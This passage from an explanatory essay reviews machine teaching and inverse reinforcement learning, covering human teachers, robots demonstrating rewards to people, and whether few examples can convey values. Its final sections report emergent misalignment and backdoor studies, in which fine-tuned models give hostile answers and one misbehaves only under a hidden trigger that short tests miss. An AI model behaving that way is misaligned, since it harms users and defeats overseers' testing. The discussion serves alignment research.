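Another NIPS reviewer wondered whether people simply behave more randomly when they teach. In the final paper, Ho and colleagues compared their teaching model with an ordinary planning model whose level of randomness was fitted to the data. The teaching model still fitted the teachers' actions better, so randomness alone is an unlikely explanation.

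Finally, Ho and colleagues gave the walks to a standard IRL program, which looked for the reward that made the walks most likely and didn't assume that anyone was teaching. It came closer to the true weights when the walks came from people who were teaching. They present this as a chart of average distances, without a statistical test, and don't compare the human walks with the smallest possible teaching set. The result suggests that a literal learner can benefit from human teaching. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, note that chosen examples work best when learners know that someone chose them, but the pedagogic robot in Milli and Dragan's test didn't gain from assuming this.

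### Training people to give rewards

A person can score a robot's actions instead of demonstrating a task. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025), 20 people taught a robot arm to move to a point. The program showed a position and a possible move, and the person set a reward with a slider. The robot had eight numbers to learn, so it needed at least eight scores.

Half the participants received guidance derived from machine teaching. While they practised, a second bar showed the ideal score for each move. The practice examples changed one thing at a time, such as the distance from the target or the size of the move. The other half practised on the same examples without the second bar. Everyone then taught the robot again without help.

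With guidance, the errors in people's scores fell by 83%, and the robot's deviation from the ideal path fell by 89%. The group without guidance didn't improve significantly. Before and after the training, participants also taught a second skill that the training didn't cover, moving to a line. The guided group's scoring errors on this skill fell by 64%, and the robot's deviation fell by 70%. The abstract attributes the drop in deviation to the training, but it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.27).

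The evidence for better scoring is also weaker than the paper's p-values suggest. They are about 10⁻¹³ for the first skill and 5 × 10⁻⁹ for the second, from a Wilcoxon test, which compares ranks. With ten people measured twice, the smallest p-value this test can give is about 0.002, so the analysis must have treated scores from the same person as independent. This exaggerates how certain the result is.

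It also isn't clear that people learned how to teach. The ideal scores for both skills follow the same rule, which penalises distance from the target and large moves, so someone who learned the rule for the point could apply it to the line. The penalty on large moves is hard to guess. In one practice example, the largest move takes the arm exactly to the target but gets the lowest score, because the designers wanted smooth motion. Cakmak and Lopes told all their participants what the robot should prefer, whereas here the teaching guidance itself revealed much of this.

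The program also picked the positions and moves in the tests at random, so the participants didn't choose the examples. The experiment shows that people can learn to score given actions more accurately, but it doesn't test whether they can find a small, informative set.

### Why people differ from the optimal teacher

The gap exists partly because people don't know what makes an example informative. Asking them to be efficient didn't improve their choice of examples, but advice about which examples are informative usually did. However, people also learn something about the learner from such advice. When Cakmak and Lopes explained that close decisions are informative, participants could have learned a general principle of teaching or discovered that this robot could handle difficult examples. One could separate these effects by describing only how the learner works and letting people work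 out the strategy themselves. Cakmak and Thomaz believed such an explanation would help, but they expected it to take too long and didn't try it.

People may also be teaching well for a different learner. In the experiment with faces, many changed one feature at a time even when several were irrelevant. Cakmak and Thomaz think they might have been treating the program like a human student, who would find it hard to follow many changes at once. They call people's teaching suboptimal only for the learners they tested. Starting with clear cases can also suit some programs, and the computed teacher in *Iterative Machine Teaching* tended to begin with easy examples for learners that adjust their weights a little after each one. Teaching for a different learner is a less convincing explanation when people stop too early or start a walk right beside the goal, where there is little left to decide.

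A third possibility is that people avoid close decisions because mistakes are more likely there. In the study of graspable objects, some participants labeled objects near the boundary inconsistently, so caution would have been reasonable. Caution can't explain much of the gap in Cakmak and Lopes's study, where the program drew every path correctly and 35 of the 40 people who got no advice still didn't choose an optimal set.

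When a learner expects its teacher to make mistakes, clear examples can be nearly as informative as close ones, though this expectation alone doesn't make them better. Suppose a robot's owner will accept a detour of up to about ten and a half minutes for shade. The owner could demonstrate this with close decisions, accepting ten minutes and refusing eleven, or with clearer ones, accepting eight and refusing thirteen. If the learner expects no mistakes and initially considers every limit equally likely, the standard deviation of its estimate is 0.29 minutes after the close decisions and 1.44 after the clear ones. If it instead uses the Boltzmann model and expects a person to accept a detour one minute beyond their limit 27% of the time, the standard deviations are 1.84 and 2.32 minutes. Close decisions are still better, but they lose most of their advantage. None of these experiments varied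 how reliable the learner thought the teacher was, so they can't show whether human teachers take this into account.

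## Optimal demonstrations shown to people

A robot can also teach its own reward function to a person. A program can pick demonstrations from which the person should be able to predict what the robot will do in other situations. For instance, a passenger in a self-driving car might want to know when it will cut in front of other cars. The robot could display the weights of its reward function, but people can find it hard to work out behaviour from a list of numbers, as Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) point out in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

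Experiments of this kind show whether a set of demonstrations that is optimal for an idealised learner is also good for a real one.

### When one example should be enough

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) used a simulated car on a three-lane road with one other car. The car's reward had five features, including its distance from the other car and how sharply it accelerated. A program picked traffic situations from a set of 21,216 and showed the car's optimal path in each. At each step it added the situation that most increased the probability a simulated viewer would assign to the true feature weights.

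If the viewer discards all weights under which another path would have been better, a single situation is enough to identify the car's weights, because every other candidate set would lead to a path at least slightly different from the car's. But a person would have to notice those slight differences and know which weights explain them.

Huang and colleagues therefore also modelled viewers who make approximate comparisons. Let d be the distance between the path shown and the best path under candidate weights w. A tolerant viewer keeps w if d is small enough, while a gradual viewer only makes w less likely as d increases:

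$$\text{tolerant: } P(\text{path} \mid w) \propto \begin{cases} 1 & d \le \tau \\ 0 & d > \tau \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{gradual: } P(\text{path} \mid w) \propto e^{-\lambda d}$$

Suppose the best paths under three candidates differ from the one shown by 0, 1 and 6 metres on average, and the viewer initially considers all three equally likely. An exact viewer keeps only the first. A tolerant viewer with τ = 2 keeps the first two, and a gradual viewer with λ = 0.5 gives them probabilities of 60%, 37% and 3%. Huang and colleagues also tried measuring d by lost reward, or by whether the two paths involve the same manoeuvre. They chose values of τ and λ that made the program show several examples, rather than fitting them to human data.

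Huang and colleagues tested the models on 191 people, 30 of whom they excluded for failing an attention check. In each of six new situations, participants picked the car's path from four options and rated their confidence. Participants did best with examples chosen for a tolerant viewer who compares physical distance, and significantly better than with the single example for an exact viewer (p = 0.025). But the researchers selected this model after seeing the results, as the best of five approximate models. Correcting for five comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.13.

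In a follow-up, 33 people saw eight random situations. The best model's examples weren't significantly better than the random ones (p = 0.23), and the single example appeared worse.

The number of examples had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.03), but which manoeuvres people had seen did matter. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car but never behind one were worse at predicting when it would merge behind than people who had seen neither. They seem to have concluded that the car always merges in front. A learner that only discards reward weights that are inconsistent with the demonstrations wouldn't make this inference, because one merge in front is consistent with merging behind in other traffic.

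Huang and colleagues then had the program add examples until it had shown every manoeuvre, and tested the new sets on new participants. With this addition, the best model's examples did beat random ones (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Random examples that covered every manoeuvre were not significantly better than ordinary random ones (p = 0.159).

### Making the demonstrations easier

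Lee, Admoni and Simmons built on SCOT. In one of their three games, a robot delivers a package and receives a reward of −1 for each action and −3 for entering mud. If the robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud, the viewer can infer that mud is at least twice as bad as a step. Participants knew the features but not their weights. The games replaced mud and other objects with abstract shapes so that participants couldn't guess the weights from experience.

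In the first study, 54 people saw either SCOT's two or three demonstrations for each game or the same number of less informative ones. They then had to find the best path in new environments. The SCOT group got 61% right, compared with 65% and 67% for the groups that saw demonstrations of medium and low informativeness. These differences weren't significant, but they don't suggest that SCOT's choice helped. The more informative the demonstrations were for the ideal learner, the less informative people tended to rate them.

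Lee and colleagues didn't test anyone who had seen no demonstrations, so we don't know how much any of the groups learned.

In the second study, 108 people saw five demonstrations per game. The program varied two things:

- *Order of difficulty.* It moved from demonstrations that left many possible weights to ones that left few, or did the reverse, or showed only highly informative ones. This made no difference overall. On the hardest tests, people who saw only informative demonstrations got 46% right, compared with 34% for those who moved from easy to hard.
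- *Appearance.* It chose demonstrations with little visual clutter that closely resembled the previous one, so that a change in the robot's behaviour was easy to connect to a change in the environment. On the hardest tests, these people got 45% right, compared with 31% for people who saw cluttered and dissimilar demonstrations. There was no significant difference on easier tests.

The second comparison probably overstates the benefit of a clear presentation, because the program made the other group's demonstrations as cluttered and dissimilar as possible. The comparison doesn't measure how much a clearer presentation would improve SCOT's ordinary choices.

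The half-spaces were much better at predicting which tests people would find hard. Across both studies, people got 89% right when many different weights would have produced the robot's path, and 36% when few would have.

### The alternatives a person considers

SCOT may have done poorly because people compare a demonstration with different alternatives than SCOT does. Each of SCOT's alternatives changes one action and then returns to the robot's usual policy, so one might go around a patch of mud and then straight through the next. Lee, Admoni and Simmons argue in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that people are unlikely to think of such a path, because no reward in the delivery game would make it the best one.

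They compare the demonstration with the whole path that the person would expect. If the person believes the weights are w, and π_w is the best policy under those weights, the demonstration implies

$$w^* \cdot (\mu_{\pi^*} - \mu_{\pi_w}) \ge 0$$

where both feature counts begin at the start of the demonstration. Suppose the person has seen the robot take two extra steps to avoid mud and now thinks that mud might be five times as bad as a step. The robot next faces mud that would take four extra steps to avoid. The person expects a detour, but the robot goes straight through, which shows that mud is at most four times as bad as a step. This limit doesn't necessarily appear among the one-action comparisons.

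To choose demonstrations, the program samples weights the person might still believe and works out the path each predicts. It then shows the demonstration that rules out the most weights and repeats this with those that remain.

The study had 216 participants, and the analysis included 212. Half saw demonstrations chosen with one-action alternatives, and the other half saw demonstrations chosen with the alternatives a person might expect. Within each half, some people learned about two features at a time before seeing all three together. All four methods would have left an ideal learner with equally little uncertainty.

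| Alternatives used | Features introduced | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action changed | All together | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| One action changed | Gradually | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Path the person might expect | All together | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Path the person might expect | Gradually | 91% | 45% | 68% |

The new method raised the average score on hard tests from 37% to 44% (p = 0.048) but lowered it on easy tests from 90% to 83% (p = 0.002). The loss on easy tests came from the group that saw all the features together, as the table shows. A demonstration that contradicts what a person expects may be too much to absorb when it also involves several unknown weights. The group with the highest average reported the most mental effort, and the overall differences between the four groups weren't significant.

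### Checking what the person has learned

In both of these studies, the program assumed that people learned what each demonstration implied. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, replaced this assumption with tests during the lesson and a less rigid model of the person's beliefs. The model consists of many candidate weights, each with a probability. If a demonstration gives the half-space w · d ≥ 0, with w and d scaled to length 1, the program multiplies each candidate's probability by

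$$\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \cdot d \ge 0 \\ e^{\kappa\, w \cdot d} & \text{if } w \cdot d < 0 \end{cases}$$

and rescales the results. Here κ determines how much the program thinks people learn from one demonstration. Wrong candidates become less likely without disappearing, so the program can raise their probability again if the person makes a mistake in a test.

The formula also shows why repetition can help. With κ = 5, a candidate that is only slightly wrong, at w · d = −0.1, keeps 61% of its weight after one demonstration, and it takes six to bring this down to 5%. A candidate at −0.5 keeps only 8% after one. An ideal half-space learner would discard both candidates after one demonstration.

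The study compared three ways of teaching in the delivery game and a harder game, in which a robot decides whether to fetch a skateboard. One group only watched demonstrations. A second group also took tests and saw the right answer after a mistake. A third group got the same tests and corrections, plus a demonstration aimed at the mistake and more tests until they answered correctly. The analysis included 204 of the 206 participants, 68 in each group.

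In new environments, the paths people predicted lost an average of 0.42 in reward in the first group, 0.29 in the second and 0.24 in the third. The third group's loss was 43% lower than the first's (p = 0.027), while the second group didn't differ significantly from either. All three groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests, so the third group's advantage didn't come from longer lessons. It may have come partly from practice, since the tests during the lesson used the same task as the final tests. The study doesn't show how much the model of beliefs contributed, because no group received extra help chosen without that model.

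In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tried to improve the tests. One group predicted the robot's path, a second also explained their predictions, and a third corrected a wrong path and explained the error. The wrong paths were common mistakes from Lee and colleagues' data. Of the 39 participants, 30 returned for another test 24 to 36 hours later.

The results don't establish the abstract's claim that explaining one's reasoning and seeing wrong paths improved retention. The average number of correct answers rose between the two tests in both experimental groups and fell in the control group, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.59). The difference in lost reward was not significant either (p = 0.23). Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

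### Showing a human teacher what the robot knows

A robot that is still learning can also choose examples that show a person what it already knows. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) studies people who share the teaching with someone else. If one person has taught a household robot where the cup goes, another may waste time teaching it the same thing.

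The robot shows a person two table arrangements and marks the one it believes is better. This gives the person a half-space of possible weights, just as a teacher's comparison gives one to the robot. The robot can choose a pair that summarises its average belief, or one that corrects as much as possible of the person's mistaken view of its beliefs. Suppose there are two weights, and the person thinks the robot's possible weights span 180 degrees when they span only the last 45. The summarising pair would leave the person with 112.5 degrees, and the corrective pair with exactly the right 45.

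In the experiment, 101 people took turns with a simulated co-teacher to teach a robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup. They couldn't see what the co-teacher had taught. With corrective statements, the robot's final beliefs were closer to the true reward than with average statements or none, but the effects were small and the final beliefs also depended on the co-teacher. In their own turns, people reduced the robot's expected loss more with corrective statements than with none (p = 0.038), but not significantly more than with average statements (p = 0.476). The benefit of tailoring the example to the person's beliefs is therefore uncertain. The calculation also assumes that people update their beliefs as the robot does, and the reported results don't include a direct test of this.

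### Where people depart from the half-space learner

Participants' comments and explanations suggest that many people reason about rewards. Of the 25 people in Narayan's study who had to explain themselves, 15 mostly discussed costs and trade-offs, and two mostly copied earlier demonstrations. This supports IRL as a general model of people, but not the precise version that SCOT uses, because someone can understand that mud is costly without working out that it costs between two and four steps. Lee and colleagues suspect that their 2021 tutorial encouraged people to reason about rewards by describing the features and explaining that the reward depended on them.

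Unlike the half-space learner, people also forget what they were shown. In the 2021 study, participants couldn't rewatch a demonstration, and some mistook two similar environments for the same one and thought the robot had behaved inconsistently.

A person who has inferred the right weights still has to plan with them. The hardest tests often required exact addition of rewards, and no group in the 2021 study averaged more than 50% on them. A person could therefore answer wrongly because they had the wrong weights or because they had miscalculated, and more informative demonstrations would help only with the first problem.

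The studies give only a rough idea of how many more examples people need than an ideal learner. In the 2022 study, five demonstrations of the delivery game and seven of the skateboard game gave an ideal learner all the available information. In the 2024 study, which used versions of the same games, the median lesson had 11 demonstrations and tests for delivery and 22 for the skateboard. This is two to three times as many, and people still made mistakes afterwards.

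More demonstrations alone may not be enough. In the 2021 experiments, people who saw five demonstrations, ordered from easy to hard, got about 64% of the tests right, no better than the 61% to 67% in the groups that saw two or three. In the 2024 skateboard game, people who only watched demonstrations lost 0.62 of reward on average, while those who spent part of an equally long lesson taking tests and correcting their mistakes lost 0.33.

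## Do small teaching sets mean that values can be conveyed to AI with little data?

One walk through the six-cell grid is enough to teach a robot how its owner wants it to behave there. If human values worked in the same way, a few good examples might be enough to give an AI system the right goals. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A person's values are a reward function that the learner can represent.
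2. The teacher can compute good examples, or at least recognise them.
3. The learner interprets the examples as the theory assumes.
4. The examples determine the learner's behaviour wherever it matters.

If all four premises hold, the results on teaching sets make the conclusion plausible. But most of the proofs and simulations assume these premises, so they aren't evidence for them.

### What the learner already has

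The first premise covers more than it seems to, because the learner's features supply much of the information that appears to come from the examples. In Brown and Niekum's 9×9 grids, SCOT's sets averaged about 17 state-action pairs, or a fifth of the cells. A rough count, which isn't in their paper, puts such a set at about 91 bits. There are about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose 17 of 81 cells, so naming the cells takes 57 bits. Naming one of four possible actions for each cell takes 2 bits, or another 34 in all. A list of the right action for every cell, in a fixed order, would take 162 bits.

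Measured this way, the teaching set is a little more than half as long as the complete policy. A literal learner draws its conclusions only from the actions, which make up 34 of the teaching set's 91 bits. Yet the learner in the experiment chose correctly in more than 99% of the cells, including nearly all of those it hadn't seen. It could do this because it already knew what every action did, that only eight features mattered, and which of them each cell had. Writing down the features of the cells would take another 243 bits.

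More features require more examples. If there are fewer inequalities than weights, the learner can change the weights by any amount in some direction without violating an inequality. If a large enough change in any such direction would affect behaviour, a reward with d weights needs at least d inequalities. With four actions, a single state-action pair supplies at most three, so a reward with 1,000 features needs at least 334 pairs. A whole walk can supply many inequalities. Nobody knows how many features a reward function for human values would have, or whether such a function exists.

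If the learner can't detect a feature at all, demonstrations can't reveal its weight. Haug and colleagues' teaching risk measures this problem. Brown and colleagues, in their work on value alignment verification, reply that a neural network can learn the features, and that robots can now sometimes notice when their features fail to explain what a person does and ask for help. This reasonably answers the objection that someone would have to write the features by hand, but the data used to learn the features should also count toward the data needed.

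### A teacher who cannot write the reward down

SCOT needs the true weights before it can choose any demonstrations, and a teacher who has the weights could often just send them. Eight weights, each at a precision of one part in 256, take 64 bits, compared with 91 bits for the demonstrations. Demonstrations are useful when the learner can't use a list of numbers, as when a robot explains its behaviour to a person.

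People teaching an AI human values don't have a numerical reward function for those values. Most people in Cakmak and Lopes's study failed to choose an optimal set even for a simple reward that the researchers had explained to them, though advice helped. To teach values they can't state, people would have to judge which examples are informative without being able to check.

A person who can't design a teaching set may still be able to say which of two outcomes is better. A program could infer the reward from many such answers and use it to compute a small teaching set. Brown and colleagues do something close to this for tests of a simulated self-driving car. Their program collected 100 preferences between pairs of driving paths and reduced them to a six-question test. In simulation, where the preferences came from another program with a known reward, the test correctly classified every reward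 in the evaluation as acceptable or unacceptable.

The teacher here has to give 100 answers, since the six questions come from a reward that the program has already inferred. The short test can be reused for any number of robots, but it saves effort in passing values from one machine to another, after someone has got them from a person. Getting them from a person takes as many questions as an active learner needs, which, as with thresholds, can be far more than the teaching dimension.

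### Rewards that fit any behaviour

The third premise is about how the learner infers values from actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner can infer if it assumes nothing about a person's rationality. They define the *planner* as whatever turns a person's reward into a policy, including all the person's biases. The learner sees only the policy and has to work out both the planner and the reward.

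They prove that every reward fits every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. In the six-cell grid, for example, each of these explanations fits the owner's behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Weights for white and grey |
|---|---|
| Picks the best policy | (−1, −3) |
| Picks the worst policy | (1, 3) |
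| Goes round the grey cell whatever the reward is | (0, 0), or any others |

A robot that believed the second explanation would try to help by going to the grey cell and staying there. From the top right, this would give a return of −28 under the owner's real weights, compared with −4.10 for the long route.

Demonstrations from other environments don't help, because someone who always picks the worst policy for (1, 3) acts the same in every environment as someone who picks the best policy for (−1, −3). Acting cautiously doesn't protect the robot either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that for any policy the robot adopts, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the greatest possible loss.

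Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and show that this preference doesn't help here. The first and second explanations are about equally simple, because a program only has to reverse two signs to turn one into the other. A short program can also turn any explanation into the third, by running the planner to get the policy and then describing the person as following that policy regardless of reward. The third explanation is therefore never much longer than the shortest one.

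They also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is *more* complicated than these, because it would have to specify how strong every bias is, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and how much for wine. This is a conjecture, which they support with examples instead of a proof. Program length also depends on the programming language, and they concede that the reasonable explanation could be the shortest in a contrived language. But the sign reversal is a problem even if the conjecture is false.

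In practice, a learner can start with stronger assumptions about the teacher. SCOT's learner assumes that the teacher behaves optimally, which rules out the second and third explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that people must share some of them, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational. Their result means that a learner can't get these assumptions from the demonstrations, so any claim about how few demonstrations are enough includes assumptions about the teacher.

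Deliberate teaching also has an advantage over observation. A smoker who wants to quit shows a preference for cigarettes every time they light one, but wouldn't choose that as an example of what they value. Teachers can leave out mistakes they know about, but not those they don't recognise, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases.

### Assumptions that are nearly right

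A learner that rules out absurd planners may still assume one that is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a model of behaviour robust to a particular error if a learner that uses it still infers a reward equivalent to the true one. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures how far apart the inferred and true rewards can be, on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies the same way) to 1 (they rank them in opposite orders).

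If the learner's discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, or if there is any error in the transition probabilities, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards. This holds both for learners that assume optimal behaviour and for those that allow for mistakes.

Potential-based shaping shows how such a small error can matter so much. If the shaping is built for a discount factor of 0.9 but the real one is 0.91, the additions no longer cancel along a path. They leave −0.01 times the potential of each state the agent visits, before discounting:

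$$\gamma_2^{\,t-1}\,(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s_t), \qquad \gamma_1 = 0.9,\ \gamma_2 = 0.91$$

With potentials of around 10,000, that is about 100 per visit, far more than ordinary rewards of 1 or 2. Errors in the transition probabilities have a similar effect. Rewards of +1,000 and −1,000 for two equally likely outcomes cancel on average, but if the real chances are 51% and 49%, they add 20 on average.

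These theorems are about guarantees, which a single pair of badly matched rewards can break, so they don't show that errors of this size are common. The paper suggests that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, and in the six-cell grid it does, because two weights leave no room for shaping. Even a fairly large mistake about the discount factor causes only a modest error there. A learner that assumes 0.8 instead of 0.9 concludes from the long walk that grey is at least 2.15 times as bad as white, when the correct figure is 2.54. As the paper points out, though, the restricted set must still contain the true reward, so this reply depends on the first premise.

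Another of its theorems concerns small errors in the observed policy. A demonstrator who slightly prefers one of two routes and sometimes makes mistakes will behave almost exactly like someone who slightly prefers the other, so the learner can easily confuse the two. The scale counts this as the greatest possible error because it ignores the size of the rewards, but the resulting policy loss for the teacher is small.

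Some errors in the learner's model of the demonstrator do no harm if there is enough data. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model but misjudges how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action will infer a reward that is too large or too small, but still rank all policies correctly. This holds only when the learner knows the demonstrator's exact probabilities of choosing each action. Teaching sets are small, and the assumed reliability matters in small samples. In gridworld simulations with few demonstrations, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the learner did best when it assumed a less rational expert than the real one.

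People also depart from the standard models in systematic ways. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) studies people with limited attention. Suppose a driver watching for traffic cones keeps driving over the ice between them. A learner that assumes unlimited attention could conclude that the driver likes ice, and the paper's standard IRL program includes a bonus for ice that allows this explanation. The paper notes that some sensible-looking reward may always fit such behaviour well enough. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that the learner has explained the driver's behaviour correctly.

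*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) addresses records, for example from healthcare, that leave out something the decision-maker saw at the time. A good decision then looks like a poor one, and the learner infers a misleading reward. The paper's method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions optimal. A doctor who picks a few cases to teach a program would face the same problem, and with so few cases, each misleading one would have more influence on the inferred reward.

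Better models of people can reduce these errors. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists earlier work in which learners inferred rewards more accurately by modelling a person's uncertainty or by learning how the person falls short of the optimum. It adds that all this work assumes the person's behaviour doesn't change over time, whereas people often learn as they go. A small teaching set is also unlikely to contain enough data to learn both a particular person's reward and their mistakes.

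### Behaviour outside the lesson

The fourth premise is that the examples determine what the learner does in situations the teacher cares about but hasn't shown. Demonstrations in one environment can't guarantee this, and Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback of other kinds can leave the reward ambiguous there.

The learner doesn't have to resolve every ambiguity, though. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that a learned reward can carry over to new environments even if the learner hasn't fully identified it. The proof requires that the environments the learner learned from have linearly independent transition matrices, meaning that the effects of actions in any one environment aren't a weighted combination of their effects in the others.

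A teacher might satisfy such a condition for a household robot by rearranging the furniture. But for values in general, nobody could arrange many of the important situations for a lesson. A teacher can't start an epidemic to show how to ration vaccines. The teacher could describe an epidemic and say which plan is better, as with the comparisons that Larian and colleagues study, but then the learner has to respond to the description as it would to the real event.

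### Small fine-tuning sets

The idea that values can be conveyed with little data is more plausible for large language models than for robots in grids. Pretraining exposes a model to an enormous amount of human writing, so it can already represent many human concepts and imitate many kinds of people. A few examples may then only need to select among behaviours the model can already produce. Ten bits are enough to pick one of a thousand possibilities, however complicated each one is. As with the broken switches, a learner that can rule out more at the start needs fewer examples.

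In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues turned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters into a fairly capable assistant by training it on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. This early result encouraged the view that values can be conveyed to AI with little data. More recent experiments have changed a model's behavior well beyond the subject of the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. About 20% of the time, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code. Training didn't have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

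Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, later found the same pattern with other data, including bad medical advice, and in smaller models, with as few as half a billion parameters. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 facts that fit Hitler's biography but are harmless one by one, such as a fondness for Wagner. The model took on Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects. Small datasets can also improve a model's behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore a model that had gone wrong in this way.

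So a small set of examples can change a model's conduct broadly, which supports the idea that the model has already learned much of what it needs during pretraining. But nobody designed the insecure code to teach hostility. The examples were also consistent with a model that writes insecure code and is otherwise pleasant, and the model's pretraining and the fine-tuning method determined how it generalised beyond them. A teacher who uses a few examples to convey good values relies on the same process, without a list of the alternatives that the examples have to rule out.

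That is also why neither 6,000 nor 90 is a measured teaching dimension. A teaching dimension is defined for a known class of hypotheses and a learner that learns the target exactly. These experiments have neither, and a model that gives hostile answers a fifth of the time hasn't learned one definite rule. Nobody searched for the smallest set that would work, though Betley and colleagues found that fewer distinct examples of insecure code had a weaker effect, even with the same amount of training. The figures also leave out pretraining, without which 90 facts about a person's tastes would teach a model almost nothing.

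### Testing a learner instead of teaching it

A teacher who can't be sure that a lesson has worked might find out with a test. Brown and colleagues study when a short test can certify that a robot's values match a person's. They call a robot exactly aligned in an environment if, from every state, it earns the highest possible return under the person's reward. This is stricter than requiring zero policy loss, which is only an average over starting states.

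They prove that an exact test exists if the robot acts optimally for some reward, and that reward is a weighted sum of features the person and robot share. The tester needs one of four kinds of access:

- the robot's weights, which takes one question;
- its reward in particular states, which takes at most k questions for k features, since each answer gives a linear equation for the weights;
- the values it assigns to states and actions, from which the tester can work out the rewards;
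- its preferences between paths.

The tester computes the inequalities for the person's policy, makes them strict, removes the redundant ones, and checks whether the robot satisfies the rest. In the six-cell grid, two questions are enough. The first is whether the robot, in the cell below the goal, would rather go straight up than bump into the wall first. The second is whether, from the top right, it prefers the long route to the one through the grey cell. A robot that strictly prefers the first option both times has weights with w₀ < 0 and 2.539w₀ > w₁, so it behaves correctly from every cell. The same two questions work for every robot that meets the assumptions, and the tester never has to compute a robot's policy.

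Passing the test shows only that a robot behaves correctly in this grid, so it may still go wrong once the owner closes the bottom row. An aligned robot can also fail the test. Suppose someone likes tea and coffee equally and prefers either to nothing. A robot that prefers tea to nothing, and nothing to coffee, will always make tea, which suits this person perfectly. But it will fail a question about whether coffee is better than nothing.

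A tester who can only watch what the robot does can't test it exactly, because the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same state. Brown and colleagues therefore tried three ways of choosing states in which to check the robot's action. In random grids, checking states along SCOT's demonstrations was the most accurate of the three and nearly perfect. A good teaching set can therefore also serve as a good test, at least for simulated robots that act optimally for some reward.

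They also prove that two questions can verify a robot, to within a chosen error, in every environment with the same states and reward. Finding an unknown reward takes more questions as the number of states grows, but a tester needs only two because they already know the right answer, just as two questions can check whether someone has put a threshold at 9. Each question for a robot is very large, however, because the tester has to build a special environment and see the robot's entire policy in it. With 100 states, the two answers contain 200 actions.

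The tests work less well when the values come from a real person. In the driving task, the best tests came from simulated preferences, while a pilot with real human preferences produced a test that was right 72% of the time. Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that verification is possible even when the person and the robot don't share exactly the same features, but a test with that accuracy can't certify a robot's values.

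A short test is also much weaker for a learner that doesn't consistently follow one reward. If a language model gives hostile answers to 20% of questions at random, it will pass six questions 26% of the time. Asking more questions would make such a model easier to catch, but Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. It gave hostile answers to other questions when the trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the trigger could have asked thousands of questions without finding anything wrong.
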